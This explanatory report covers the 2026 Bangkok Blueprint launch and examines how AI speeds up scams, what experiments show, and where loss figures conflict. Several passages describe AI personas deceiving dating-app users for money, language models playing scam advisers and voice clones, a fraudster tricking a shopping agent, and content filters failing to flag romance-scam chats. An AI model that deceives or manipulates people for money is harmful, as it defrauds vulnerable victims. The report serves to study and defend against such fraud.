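# The October 2026 Bangkok warning that AI-driven fraud could erode trust in finance

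## What did Georgieva and Bailey say in Bangkok?

On 14 October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank released the Bangkok Blueprint, a framework for fighting cyber-enabled fraud, at their annual meetings in Thailand. Cyber-enabled fraud is deception for money through digital channels such as messages, calls, advertisements, apps and online payments. At the launch, Kristalina Georgieva, the managing director of the IMF, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI is making this kind of fraud worse and that the fraud could undermine people's trust in the financial system. They made different arguments and sometimes had different dangers in mind.

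The annual meetings bring together finance ministers and central bank governors from most of the world. The 2026 meetings ran from 12 to 18 October and were the first in Thailand since 1991, according to the IMF's *2026 Annual Meetings* page. The IMF monitors its members' economies and lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, while the World Bank lends for development. Georgieva, a Bulgarian economist, has led the IMF since 2019. In the months before the Bangkok meetings, its staff worked on the economic effects of AI and on cyber-resilience, and the Blueprint was to be a centrepiece of that work, according to Nation Thailand's *Road to Bangkok 2026*.

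Staff of the IMF and the World Bank wrote the Bangkok Blueprint. The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank, supplied information and comments, according to *รู้จัก “Bangkok Blueprint”* (2026), an explainer from the public broadcaster Thai PBS. The Blueprint lists 12 considerations for governments, regulators and firms. The World Bank's official summary, *The Bangkok Blueprint for Fraud-Resilient Financial Services* (2026), describes it as nonprescriptive and as less than formal policy guidance.

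Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, opened the launch by tracing online fraud from the chain emails of the early 2000s to deepfakes, AI-generated or AI-altered images, voices and videos that pass for real people. ThaiPublica's *ธปท. ผนึก IMF–World Bank Group* (2026) lists the panelists who followed: Georgieva, Bailey, World Bank Group managing director and chief financial officer Anshula Kant, and National Bank of Rwanda governor Soraya Hakuziyaremye. Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, moderated. Bailey also took part as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries. The FSB cannot make law, so its members agree on standards and national authorities decide how to put them into force.

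### What the panel argued

Georgieva began with the people who have gained most from digital finance, those whom banks had never served. She said mobile payments and online accounts had given them access to financial services, but the spread of fraud now threatens to reverse those gains, AsiaOne reported in *IMF, World Bank launch 'Bangkok Blueprint' to fight cyber fraud* (2026). Economists use the term financial inclusion for the share of people who have and use accounts, payments, savings and credit from regulated providers. These providers (banks, payment firms and e-money companies) make up the formal financial system, which doesn't include cash kept at home or neighbourhood moneylenders.

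Georgieva told the audience that digital finance helps small traders get credit, and that if fraud destroys trust, Bangkok's street-food sellers will suffer badly and frightened people may withdraw from the system, according to *เหตุฉ้อโกงชนวนวิกฤติระดับมหภาค ไทยชู “Bangkok Blueprint” สู่ความร่วมมือโลก* (2026) in the Thai business daily bangkokbiznews. Posttoday's *ผู้นำองค์กรการเงินโลก ชู Bangkok Blueprint ผนึกกำลังสกัดภัยฉ้อโกงไซเบอร์* (2026) adds her concern that people might go back to keeping cash under the bed, which would reduce the economy's potential. Both outlets reported her remarks in Thai, so they give her meaning, not her exact words. A bank cannot lend out savings kept under a mattress, and a food seller who stops taking digital payments also stops building the sales record that a lender might want to see.

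Georgieva went further, saying that fraud is no longer merely a matter of consumer protection or ordinary policing but a systemic risk that bears directly on macroeconomic stability. In financial regulation, a systemic risk is one that can spread from a single firm or market and damage the whole system. The official summary of the Blueprint is more cautious. It calls fraud a "systemic policy challenge", meaning that it needs coordinated action across many sectors, and says that losses could "potentially undermine trust". Macroeconomic stability is the IMF's responsibility, so an official who wants the IMF to work on fraud has to show that fraud affects it.

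Georgieva seems to have said little about AI itself. According to bangkokbiznews, she described it as a tool that is increasing the scale and severity of fraud, and she put worldwide losses from digital fraud at half a trillion to a trillion dollars a year. That figure covers all digital fraud, with or without AI. Her written statement for the launch, which RYT9's *IMF&World Bank* (2026) carries in Thai, doesn't mention AI. In it, she called trust the foundation of every financial system and urged countries to fight fraud together so that people keep their confidence in the technology behind growth and inclusion.

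She also proposed three principles. Governments should have a national strategy against fraud, with a clear message from the top and someone plainly in charge. They should put prevention first, because stopping a fraud costs far less than compensating its victims. And they should share the response. Thai accounts differ on this last principle. Bangkokbiznews reported that she wanted a network of cooperation that spreads responsibility across society instead of leaving it with the central bank. Posttoday reported that she called for a jointly designed, fair and well-governed system for compensating victims. She may well have said both. The difference would matter to a government following her advice, because agreeing to share the work of stopping fraud doesn't commit anyone to compensating victims. The bangkokbiznews version is closer to the Blueprint, which calls for a "whole-of-ecosystem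 response".

Bailey also spoke about trust, both in money and in technology. Koopman (2026), in *Bailey demands crackdown on 'downright criminal' social media fraud*, quotes him in English as saying, "If we don't have trust in money, we don't operate as a society". Central bankers have long held this idea, since a banknote or bank balance is useful only because everyone expects everyone else to accept it. According to bangkokbiznews, Bailey said regulators and firms must protect trust in technology through supervision and human control. The forecast that frightened savers will return to cash was Georgieva's, not Bailey's. Koopman reports that he had a broader concern, that scams, AI-generated content and more sophisticated cyber-attacks could wear away public confidence.

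His main practical complaint was that social media companies carry little responsibility for the fraud that passes through their platforms. He also admitted that the G20's plan for faster and cheaper cross-border payments has missed its original deadlines. He said the United Kingdom would keep pressing for the plan when it chairs the G20 in 2027. In the same passage, bangkokbiznews includes the remark that faster payments are of no use if the system is unsafe and makes fraud easier.

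Kant recalled that after the Covid-19 pandemic, street vendors and vegetable sellers in India put up QR codes to take payments, which allowed people who could not read to earn a living. Such sellers have nothing in reserve, so a single fraud can become a crisis for the whole family. She wanted firms to design protection into financial products from the start, and to monitor how money moves through an account as well as check who opened it. CGAP, a partnership for financial inclusion based at the World Bank, had made similar arguments before the meetings. It hopes for a world where "everyone can use digital finance without fear", and considers the resources for protecting customers in emerging and developing economies grossly insufficient.

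One of Kant's figures fits uneasily with Georgieva's fear. Kant said that 75% of adults in emerging markets now have an account, up from 40% fifteen years ago. At the same launch, Vitai Ratanakorn, the governor of the Bank of Thailand, presented data showing that cyber-enabled fraud cases had nearly tripled in ten years. The two figures show no sign of people retreating from the formal financial system as fraud grew, but they don't refute Georgieva. Accounts might have spread even faster without fraud, and people can have accounts they don't use.

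### Where "faster, wider and more costly" comes from

The short form of the warning, that AI makes fraud faster, wider and more costly, combines statements about different things. Georgieva tied AI to the scale and severity of fraud. The Blueprint describes greater "scale, speed, and sophistication" but attributes it to the digitalisation of finance, and the official summary does not mention AI. Instant bank transfers, for example, help fraudsters whether or not they use AI.

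The nearest match for the wording comes from a letter Bailey wrote to the G20's finance officials at the end of August, six weeks earlier. It was about frontier AI, the most advanced models. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes his warning that the risks "will not respect national borders". Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026) describes the danger as attacks that become "faster, cheaper, and more scalable". But the letter is about cyberattacks on financial firms, and breaking into a bank's computers is quite different work from talking a pensioner out of her savings, even if criminals may use AI for both.

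Georgieva's worries about AI also went well beyond fraud. Two days after the launch, she sat on another panel in Bangkok, about AI and the world economy. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that she likened the technology to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and run people over. "We are racing, and the question is how ..." she said. She gave no separate figure for how much AI had added to fraud losses.

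### How a scam payment works

Banks and regulators divide payment fraud by who makes the payment. In unauthorised fraud, money leaves an account without the customer's consent, for instance after a thief steals a card number. In authorised fraud, or a scam, the fraudster manipulates the victim into making the payment herself. The Blueprint describes cyber-enabled fraud as moving increasingly towards the authorised kind. This is a problem for banks because the usual security checks test whether the real customer is giving the order, and scam payments pass that test.

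In June 2026, deepfake advertisements on X showed Bailey fighting Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform UK party, and directed users to fraudulent websites. Bailey said the Bank had found it "very hard" to trace and remove the advertisements.

Suppose a woman in Leeds clicks on one. The site offers an investment and asks for her phone number. A friendly adviser calls that afternoon and keeps in touch for two weeks. She puts in £200, and a page on the site shows it growing. Then she transfers £8,000 from her bank's app, with her own password and her own thumbprint. (Transfers of this kind feature prominently in scam payments, along with credit cards, according to *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector* (2026), a study from the IMF.)

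The £8,000 goes to a mule account, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on so that investigators struggle to trace it. The account may belong to a student who rented it out for a fee, or be in the name of a person who does not exist. Within minutes somebody splits the money and sends it through several more accounts, and perhaps abroad or into cryptocurrency. Three days later the adviser stops answering the victim. Her bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze the mule account, but the account is already empty.

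Ekniti said in his opening speech that the victim may be in one country, the fraudsters in another and the money in a third, while police and regulators still work mostly within their own borders. The scam also began on a platform that no bank controls. This is why Bailey is interested in social media companies, and why the Blueprint describes measures within the financial sector as "necessary but not sufficient".

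AI can do part of the work at several points along this route. It can make the picture in the advertisement, and a language model, an AI system that writes and converses in ordinary language, can play the adviser. AI can also create the false identity used to open the mule account. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, points out that warnings about AI generating false identities and making scams more convincing go back several years.

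Some cases are hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised fraud. Kant told the audience that callers trick even doctors into revealing one-time passcodes. The doctor gives up the code willingly but never agrees to the payment that follows, so the fraud is unauthorised. The RUSI commentary, from December 2026, describes a harder case, in which a customer lets an AI agent shop and pay for her and a fraudster tricks the agent. She consented to using the agent but never saw the payment, and it is unclear who should bear the loss.

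The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, ranks cyber-enabled fraud among the most widespread and damaging crimes for profit. FATF (2026) reports that fraud accounts for more than 40% of all crime in the United Kingdom, and that scam cases in Singapore rose by 61% in two years.

### Two examples that were not fraud

Georgieva told a story from France to show what new technology can do. Hackers had broken into the system that controls shop refrigerators and turned up the temperature until the food spoiled and the shops had to throw it all away. Posttoday's reporter took the story to mean that AI and other new tools are widening the reach of fraud and making it worse. But the story as reported describes sabotage rather than fraud, since nobody is deceived and nobody pays. Even if the hackers had demanded money to leave the refrigerators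 alone, the crime would have been extortion.

Bailey did something similar when he mentioned recent news reports that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, were spreading and might take over everyday digital devices. The account in bangkokbiznews does not identify those reports, so they are hard to assess. Taking over a phone is an intrusion, but it could lead to fraud if the agent then approved a payment from the owner's banking app.

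The two dangers reinforce each other, since hackers steal customer records that scammers then use to sound like the victim's bank. But they call for different defences. A firm stops intruders by repairing software, which would not stop the woman in Leeds from sending her £8,000. Evidence that AI has become good at breaking into computers is therefore weak evidence that it has made scams more common or more costly. A reader of the Bangkok remarks has to keep the two dangers apart because the speakers did not always do so. Vitai did separate them in RYT9's report, listing fraud as one risk and cyber and operational failures as another. He put AI under a third heading, which referred to the financial industry's own use of it.

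### The warning as four claims

With the refrigerators and the runaway agents set aside, the warning about fraud comes down to a chain:

1. AI makes fraud faster, wider and more costly.
2. Fraud destroys people's trust in finance.
3. People who lose that trust leave the formal financial system.
4. Their leaving harms the economy.

Of the two, only Georgieva made the full argument that AI-driven fraud erodes trust and that lost trust leads people to leave the financial system. Even she framed the claim about AI in terms of scale and severity. Bailey's remarks support the step from fraud to lost trust, but the step from lost trust to leaving rests on Georgieva's image of cash under the bed.

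Any step in this chain might not lead to the next. Fraud could become far more common without reducing trust much if victims blame the caller or themselves rather than the bank. People could lose trust but keep their accounts because they need them to receive wages and pay rent. They could also give up one app and keep their bank. If a few people did leave, the effect on the economy would depend on how many left and what they had been using the system for.

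Fraud could also erode trust in finance even if AI played only a small part, since instant payments and organised crime were driving fraud up before language models could converse. Losses on the scale that Georgieva quoted would hurt many households even if none of them closed an account.

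## How does AI make fraud faster, wider and more costly?

Most of the work in a scam is talking to victims. Scammers have to find people worth approaching, write to them, keep them interested for days or weeks, pose as someone they would trust, and get the money out before a bank can freeze it. When people did all of this by hand, a gang's reach depended on how many workers it had, which languages they spoke and how many conversations each could keep going. AI has made writing and translation almost free and copying a face or voice cheap, but it has done much less to change how gangs move the money.

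"Faster", "wider" and "more costly" also need different evidence. A scam is faster if the gang does the same work in less time, and wider if the gang can reach people it used to leave alone. Fraud becomes more costly if there are more victims or each victim loses more. Researchers can test parts of speed and reach in experiments, but testing cost would mean stealing people's money, so the evidence on cost is indirect.

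### Finding people and writing to them

Criminals can buy stolen personal records in bulk, and AI can speed up the work of going through them. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported that August that a criminal had used Claude to analyse data from infected computers and build profiles of victims.

The fraudster next needs a message that suits the target. Researchers first measured AI's ability to write one with phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a harmful link or give up a password. In a 2024 trial with 101 volunteers, Fredrik Heiding and colleagues had AI gather public information about each person and write an email to fit. Of those who received these emails, 54% clicked the link. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary bulk phishing got 12%. The trial showed that tailoring a message to its reader no longer had to take up anyone's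 time, though it is now two years old and a click alone does not lose the reader any money.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved simple tasks such as translation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar uses, drawing on interviews with 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. In these scams, someone befriends or courts a victim online for weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment site. Most of the 115 low-level workers interviewed were survivors of human trafficking. Workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. A gang in Cambodia can now defraud Italians without an Italian speaker, and clumsy grammar is no longer a good warning sign of a scam.

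Translation also makes more elaborate scams easier to stage. One gang that OpenAI traced to Cambodia sent bulk text messages to American phones, inviting people into WhatsApp groups. There, half a dozen members discussed investments, one posing as an expert and the rest as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had produced the entire discussion in Chinese and translated it in one block.

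Fraudsters who use AI still have to reach their victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam from Cambodia that posed as a high-end dating agency for Indonesian men. The gang wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT and used a chatbot to play a flirtatious receptionist. It paid for advertising on social media aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI's investigators judged that these targeted advertisements were a key driver of engagement, and that AI-written content alone didn't seem to decide how well an operation did. This lends some support to Bailey's complaint about social media companies, since the gang found its victims through the platform's own advertising system.

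### What a cheaper contact changes

The economics of a scam fit in one line:

profit per contact = p × L − c

Here p is the chance that a contact ends in a payment, L is the average loss of a victim who pays, and c is the scammer's cost per contact. The figures in the table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Who receives the message | Profit if a contact costs $2 | Profit if a contact costs $0.02 |
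|---|---|---|
| Typical target (p = 0.1%, L = $1,000) | −$1.00 | +$0.98 |
| Sceptical target (p = 0.005%, L = $1,000) | −$1.95 | +$0.03 |
| Poor target (p = 0.1%, L = $50) | −$1.95 | +$0.03 |

If each victim loses $1,000, a scammer who spends $2 per contact needs one success in every 500 attempts to break even. At two cents per contact, one in 50,000 is enough. Cheaper contact raises the profit on people the gang was already approaching, and also makes it worth messaging people who almost never fall for scams and people who have very little to lose.

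Both groups used to have some protection because scamming them wasn't worth the effort. Gressel and colleagues found that romance-baiting gangs screen people hard in the first few conversations. Workers ask about job, family, city and investment experience, and they drop anyone with limited means, slow replies or persistent doubts, because they don't want to waste weeks of courtship. If AI carries on the conversation, the gang has less reason to drop them. Georgieva's argument in Bangkok was about street-food sellers and people new to banking, the sort of customers that a labour-intensive scam would pass over.

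The formula leaves out the cost of handling replies. If one person in a hundred answers and each answer takes $30 of a worker's time, the average cost of a contact rises by 30 cents. The typical target still brings in 68 cents, but the gang now loses 27 cents on each sceptical or poor target. So cheap first messages widen a scam only a little unless the long conversation becomes cheap as well. The formula also treats the chance of success, p, as fixed. If everyone gets ten scam messages a day, people may stop answering strangers, which would lower p for all scammers.

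Labour may also be cheaper than people in rich countries might assume. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers, whom the gangs hardly pay, were still cheaper than access to AI models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected falling AI prices to remove the barrier.

A 2026 threat assessment by Interpol, the international police organisation, found that fraud schemes using AI can bring in over four times the profit of traditional methods, according to Women's World Banking's *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams*. The comparison probably overstates what AI itself adds, because the gangs that took up AI first may have been larger and better organised, and would have earned more anyway.

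### Winning trust over days and weeks

During the long middle stage of a scam, the victim gets to know a person who doesn't exist. Gressel and colleagues used insiders' accounts to work out how one division of about 300 people in Myanmar was staffed. They found that 87% of the staff made first contact with victims or kept up conversations with them. The other 13% managed those staff, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. The conversations followed playbooks, and much of the work was copying and pasting. If AI can do this work, it can do most of the division's jobs.

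In one experiment, researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they were taking part in a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One stranger was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a language model set up to text like a person, with short messages, small mistakes and pauses. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. They also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages. One volunteer described having someone to chat with as "almost addictive".

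With 22 volunteers, those percentages come to about ten people against four. Another ten volunteers had dropped out before the end. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat from guards. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so the apps themselves may explain some of the gap. Installing a free app also takes much less trust than sending a stranger one's savings. Still, the models in the trial dated from 2024 and early 2025 and were much weaker than those of late 2026. Read cautiously, the trial suggests that AI could already hold a stranger's trust for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person could.

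A far larger study did involve a small amount of money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the most relevant one, participants received a £1 bonus and then chatted for about ten minutes with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give any part of the £1 to the charity. Compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

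The donors were paid volunteers giving money they had just received to a real charity. The study also required them to chat by text, whereas a scammer first has to get a stranger to answer. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus four and a half months later, they could detect no remaining effect on donations. But even a temporary effect could help a scammer, who may need to persuade a victim only once.

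Other findings from the same project bear more directly on fraud, because a fake investment adviser can make up as many false claims as it needs. In the experiments on political opinions, the number of factual claims a persuader made predicted how far people's views shifted, and accuracy mattered less. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt they had been lied to.

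In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's advantage over people seemed to come from the volume of text it could produce. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent a further eight hours practising against it. An AI posing as a lonely software engineer has to accept much the same limits, because no person types that fast. Gressel's team deliberately kept its AI's messages short and its replies slow. The advantage may therefore not carry over in full to romance scams. But an AI that only matched a coached debating champion, and could do so in thousands of chats at once, would still be a better scammer than most gangs could hire.

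By the spring of 2026, at least one business was working at that scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas sent roughly 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Workers in the scam compounds manage dozens of chats at a time, so at 50 chats per worker, a gang would need about 500 people to handle 25,000 victims at once.

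Three quarters of the profiles were AI. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid for each message and video call, mainly so that suspicious users could see a live face. Users bought coins in the app to pay for further messages, so they spent the money willingly and in small amounts. Some told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and the conversation carried on. This was gentler than a fake investment site that empties an account, but it was still deception for money, and AI let the studio run the messaging, which had always needed the most workers, with almost none.

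### Borrowing a face or a voice

Many scams depend on the victim believing that the caller is a particular person or represents a particular bank. In the best-known case, in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction and thought it looked suspicious. The employee was reassured by a video call with what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. The employee then made 15 transfers worth about $25 million in total, so this was authorised fraud, like the scam in Leeds.

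Much smaller gangs now use similar methods. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from mid-2024 onwards, and more than three quarters described AI-made faces or voices as a routine part of the work. One use is a short video call to reassure a victim who has begun to have doubts. Fraudsters also imitate public figures, as they did with Bailey in the advertisements on X.

Researchers have tested AI-generated voices the most. They have tested whether a voice can pass for a specific person's, which a scammer needs when calling a mother and pretending to be her son, and whether it sounds human, which is enough when pretending to call from a bank.

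The largest test of cloned voices like the son's is *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), which played pairs of recordings of 100 public figures to 1,290 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time when both recordings were real and came from one person, 59% when one was an AI clone of that person, and 26% when the recordings came from two different people. Listeners therefore often failed to match even real recordings, and clones closed about three quarters of the gap between a stranger's voice and the real one. In an earlier test, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners accepted the clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time.

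In 78% of the judgments that Tang and Groh collected, the listener hadn't been able to name the speaker. A mother knows her son's voice better than that, and familiarity probably helps people detect a clone, but not reliably. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants recognised a clone of a voice they knew, a professor's, as fake in only 37% of cases.

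Scammers can use an AI voice to pose as a bank, and listeners often can't tell that such voices are artificial. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners identified AI voices correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a large share of the studies in this field have found between 60% and 80%. Viewers judge some AI-made faces to be more human than photographs of actual people. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices and didn't find it.

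Hardly any of this work uses what scammers say. One exception is *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a small study by Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026). They wrote openings for four scam calls, about banking, tax, a lottery and a prize, and had actors and AI voices read them. The 22 listeners judged 16 clips and got 37.5% of them right, which is worse than guessing at random. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the AI versions also had. The study used only two human voices and two artificial ones, so the score may reflect those four voices more than voices in general.

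Listeners made mistakes in both directions, which may matter more than their score. Most mistook the AI for a person in six of the eight AI clips, and a person for AI in five of the eight human clips. So people who try to protect themselves by listening for a fake voice may well hang up on their real bank.

Training people to recognize fake voices doesn't seem to be a quick solution. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial speech, but the listeners still couldn't tell them apart. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which people spotted 73% of the fakes and did only slightly better after hearing examples. At least one other study found that training did help.

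All these listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake, which gave them an advantage over a real victim, such as a woman who gets a call from what sounds like her son crying. But she can ask him a question that only he could answer, or hang up and call him back, and the listeners couldn't do either. The tests measure how convincing the voices are, but not what share of people would have paid.

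AI can also conduct an entire scam call. Bhatti and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which Figueiredo and colleagues connected a language model to a synthetic voice and a phone line, and got people to give up sensitive information at substantial rates. Scammers used to have to choose between the reach of a recorded message and the flexibility of a live caller, but a system like this offers both.

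### Moving the money

At this stage AI matters most before the victim has paid anything, when criminals are setting up mule accounts. Each account needs a named owner, and AI can invent one, with a face, an identity document and a plausible history. Chang, Duflos and Chalwe-Mulenga (2026), in *Solutions to Protect Consumers from Fraud in Digital Finance*, describe a market in which criminals with few skills can buy false identities, ready-made mule accounts and stolen personal data. They think AI has lowered both the cost of fraud and the skill it requires. AI can also help a gang pass the identity checks of banks that open accounts online, where a customer shows a document and then her face to a camera.

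The figures on AI-driven fraud come largely from companies that sell identity checks. Chang and colleagues cite one of them, Sumsub, for a 700% rise in attempted identity fraud between 2022 and 2025. The Nation reported that the head of another, VIDA Digital Identity, told an industry conference in Bangkok in April 2026 that virtually all identity fraud attempts in 2025 had used AI-made images. These firms see a great many attempts, so their claims shouldn't be dismissed, but they also have a product to sell, and the attempts their software catches are failed ones.

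AI adds little after the victim sends the payment. The £8,000 from Leeds would go through just as quickly if a person had played the adviser. Chang and colleagues cite an industry estimate that money mule activity on instant payment systems rose by 57% in 2023, before most of the AI scams described here.

The gangs seem reluctant to let AI ask victims for large sums. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers hand the victim over to a senior specialist at that point. The specialist has to read the victim's mood, improvise when she resists and run the fake investment site, and a mistake wastes weeks of work. Automating the earlier conversations would therefore bring the specialist more victims without making him any better at taking their money. That would make fraud more costly mainly by adding victims. Losses per victim could also rise if people who trust the AI more are willing to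 hand over more, but Gressel's trial didn't measure that.

### How far have scam gangs gone over to AI?

Experiments show what AI can do in a scam, but the best public evidence of how gangs use it comes from the companies that catch them. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily "as a scaling and efficiency tool". The gangs had added it to their existing methods. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to write to victims and to assign desks and dormitory beds.

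The cases from 2026 are more ambitious. The Indonesian dating scam that OpenAI reported in February combined human workers with automated chat. After the receptionist, a "mentor" pressed the victim to complete a series of paid tasks, each more expensive than the last. The gang also had ChatGPT write daily reports with a "kill" value for each victim, the amount to aim for in the final demand. OpenAI thought the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. In the same report, it described fake law firms that offered to recover scam victims' money and charged them a fee.

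In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another network, probably in the Cambodian border town of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. The group used ChatGPT to translate messages and to make pictures of forged passports, legal notices and a trading site. It also used ChatGPT to keep records of its workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to escape attempts. The group was still advertising for more workers, even though AI had made its existing ones more productive.

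These reports and the dating apps Anthropic described, where AI personas ran on their own, suggest that AI is moving from translating for scammers towards running the scams itself. They are weak evidence of how common this is, because the companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones. The sums of money come mostly from the scammers' own messages, such as a gang's daily report to its bosses, and OpenAI says it couldn't verify them.

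OpenAI also estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This is encouraging, but the estimate only counts how often each group used ChatGPT, and a scammer can use it once to write a text that goes to thousands of phones.

The companies probably miss a good deal as well. Gressel and colleagues tested three widely used content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and the filters correctly recognised none of them. The messages were friendly, attentive, free of threats and individually harmless. When a gang runs a freely available model on its own computers, its requests don't pass through these companies' systems.

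## How much money is lost, and how much of it is due to AI?

Recent estimates of how much victims lose to fraud worldwide range from under $500 billion to $1 trillion a year, and AI's share is mostly guesswork. The Bangkok launch and the first news reports of it included five loss figures.

| Who gave the figure | Losses | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Georgieva | $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion a year | World |
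| Ekniti, Thai finance minister | $1 trillion a year, "or three per cent of GDP" | World |
| Vitai, governor of the Bank of Thailand | 67% of global losses in 2024 | Asia |
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) | At least $88 billion in 2025 | Asia-Pacific |
| Bank of Thailand | 2% of GDP | Unclear |

AsiaOne reported what Ekniti and Vitai said and added the UN figure. The other two come from bangkokbiznews.

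### Checking the figures against each other

Ekniti's percentage is about three times too high for his figure of $1 trillion. According to ThaiPublica, he meant 3% of world GDP, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The IMF estimates world GDP at well over $110 trillion, so $1 trillion is a little under 1% of it, and 3% would be more than $3.3 trillion. The 3% may have originally been a figure for individual countries. The IMF study *The Rise of Cyber Events and Digital Fraud in the Financial Sector* mentions estimates of 2.5% to 4.2% of GDP for some developing countries.

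Bangkokbiznews gives the Bank of Thailand's 2% right after Georgieva's worldwide range and doesn't specify whose GDP it refers to. Two percent of world output would be more than twice the top of her range, so the Bank probably meant Thailand's. Even then the figure looks high. Two percent of Thailand's annual GDP of roughly 19 trillion baht is about 380 billion baht. The Star's *US$3.39bil lost to scams in Thailand in past year* (2025) reports a survey estimate of 110 billion baht, about 0.6% of GDP and the highest on record.

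Georgieva asked her audience to imagine what this money could do for the economy if it were safe from fraudsters. But fraud moves money from the victim to the thief, so a country is poorer by the amount stolen only if the money goes abroad, as it often does when the gang is in another country. Expressing the losses as a percentage of GDP gives a sense of their scale, but it doesn't mean the economy has shrunk by that much.

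Vitai's 67% is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. If the world loses $1 trillion, Asia's share would be $670 billion, more than seven times the UN's lower figure. Even with Georgieva's low estimate of $500 billion, Asia would lose $335 billion, nearly four times that UN figure.

The difference in years doesn't explain the gap between UNODC's estimate and Vitai's figure for 2024. UNODC's full range is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion for 2025, according to Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, and $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023, according to JURIST's *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech* (2024). If losses in 2024 fell between these two ranges, the gap is even wider.

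Differences in the countries covered account for a little more of the gap. The UN's estimate covers East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, but not India or Pakistan. A later survey put India's losses at 1.3% of GDP, which would be around $50 billion, and Pakistan's economy is far smaller. Including both countries might add tens of billions of dollars to the UN's estimate, but the gap is more than $500 billion.

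The two estimates also count different crimes. UNODC studied organised gangs that work across borders, while the surveys behind the 67% also include local fraud, such as a seller who takes payment for shoes and never sends them. This could explain much of the gap, but the main reason seems to be how the surveys measured losses. After the organisation that ran them changed its method, its total for Asia fell sharply.

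### Where the trillion came from

That organisation is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit in The Hague. In October 2024, it estimated from a survey of 24,731 people that Asia had lost $688.42 billion in 12 months (GASA, 2024). In the same announcement, it put worldwide losses at $1.026 trillion, using its 2023 data. The Asian figure is 67% of the worldwide one, so Vitai's share for 2024 seems to combine two surveys from different years.

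Officials then described the figure differently as they repeated it. In January 2026, Vitai spoke of $1.03 trillion in losses, more than two-thirds of them in Asia, The Nation reported. By June, the Bank of Thailand's spokesperson said that two-thirds of the world's fraud and scam cases occurred in the region, according to The Nation. That is a different claim, since a region can have most of the cases without most of the losses.

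Other institutions have also used the trillion-dollar figure. FATF, citing GASA's report, puts yearly illicit money flows from fraud at $1.03 trillion. The IMF study also relies on GASA for its figure of around a trillion dollars in losses in 2024. A finance minister who sees the same number from FATF, IMF staff and the Bank of Thailand could easily mistake it for three independent estimates.

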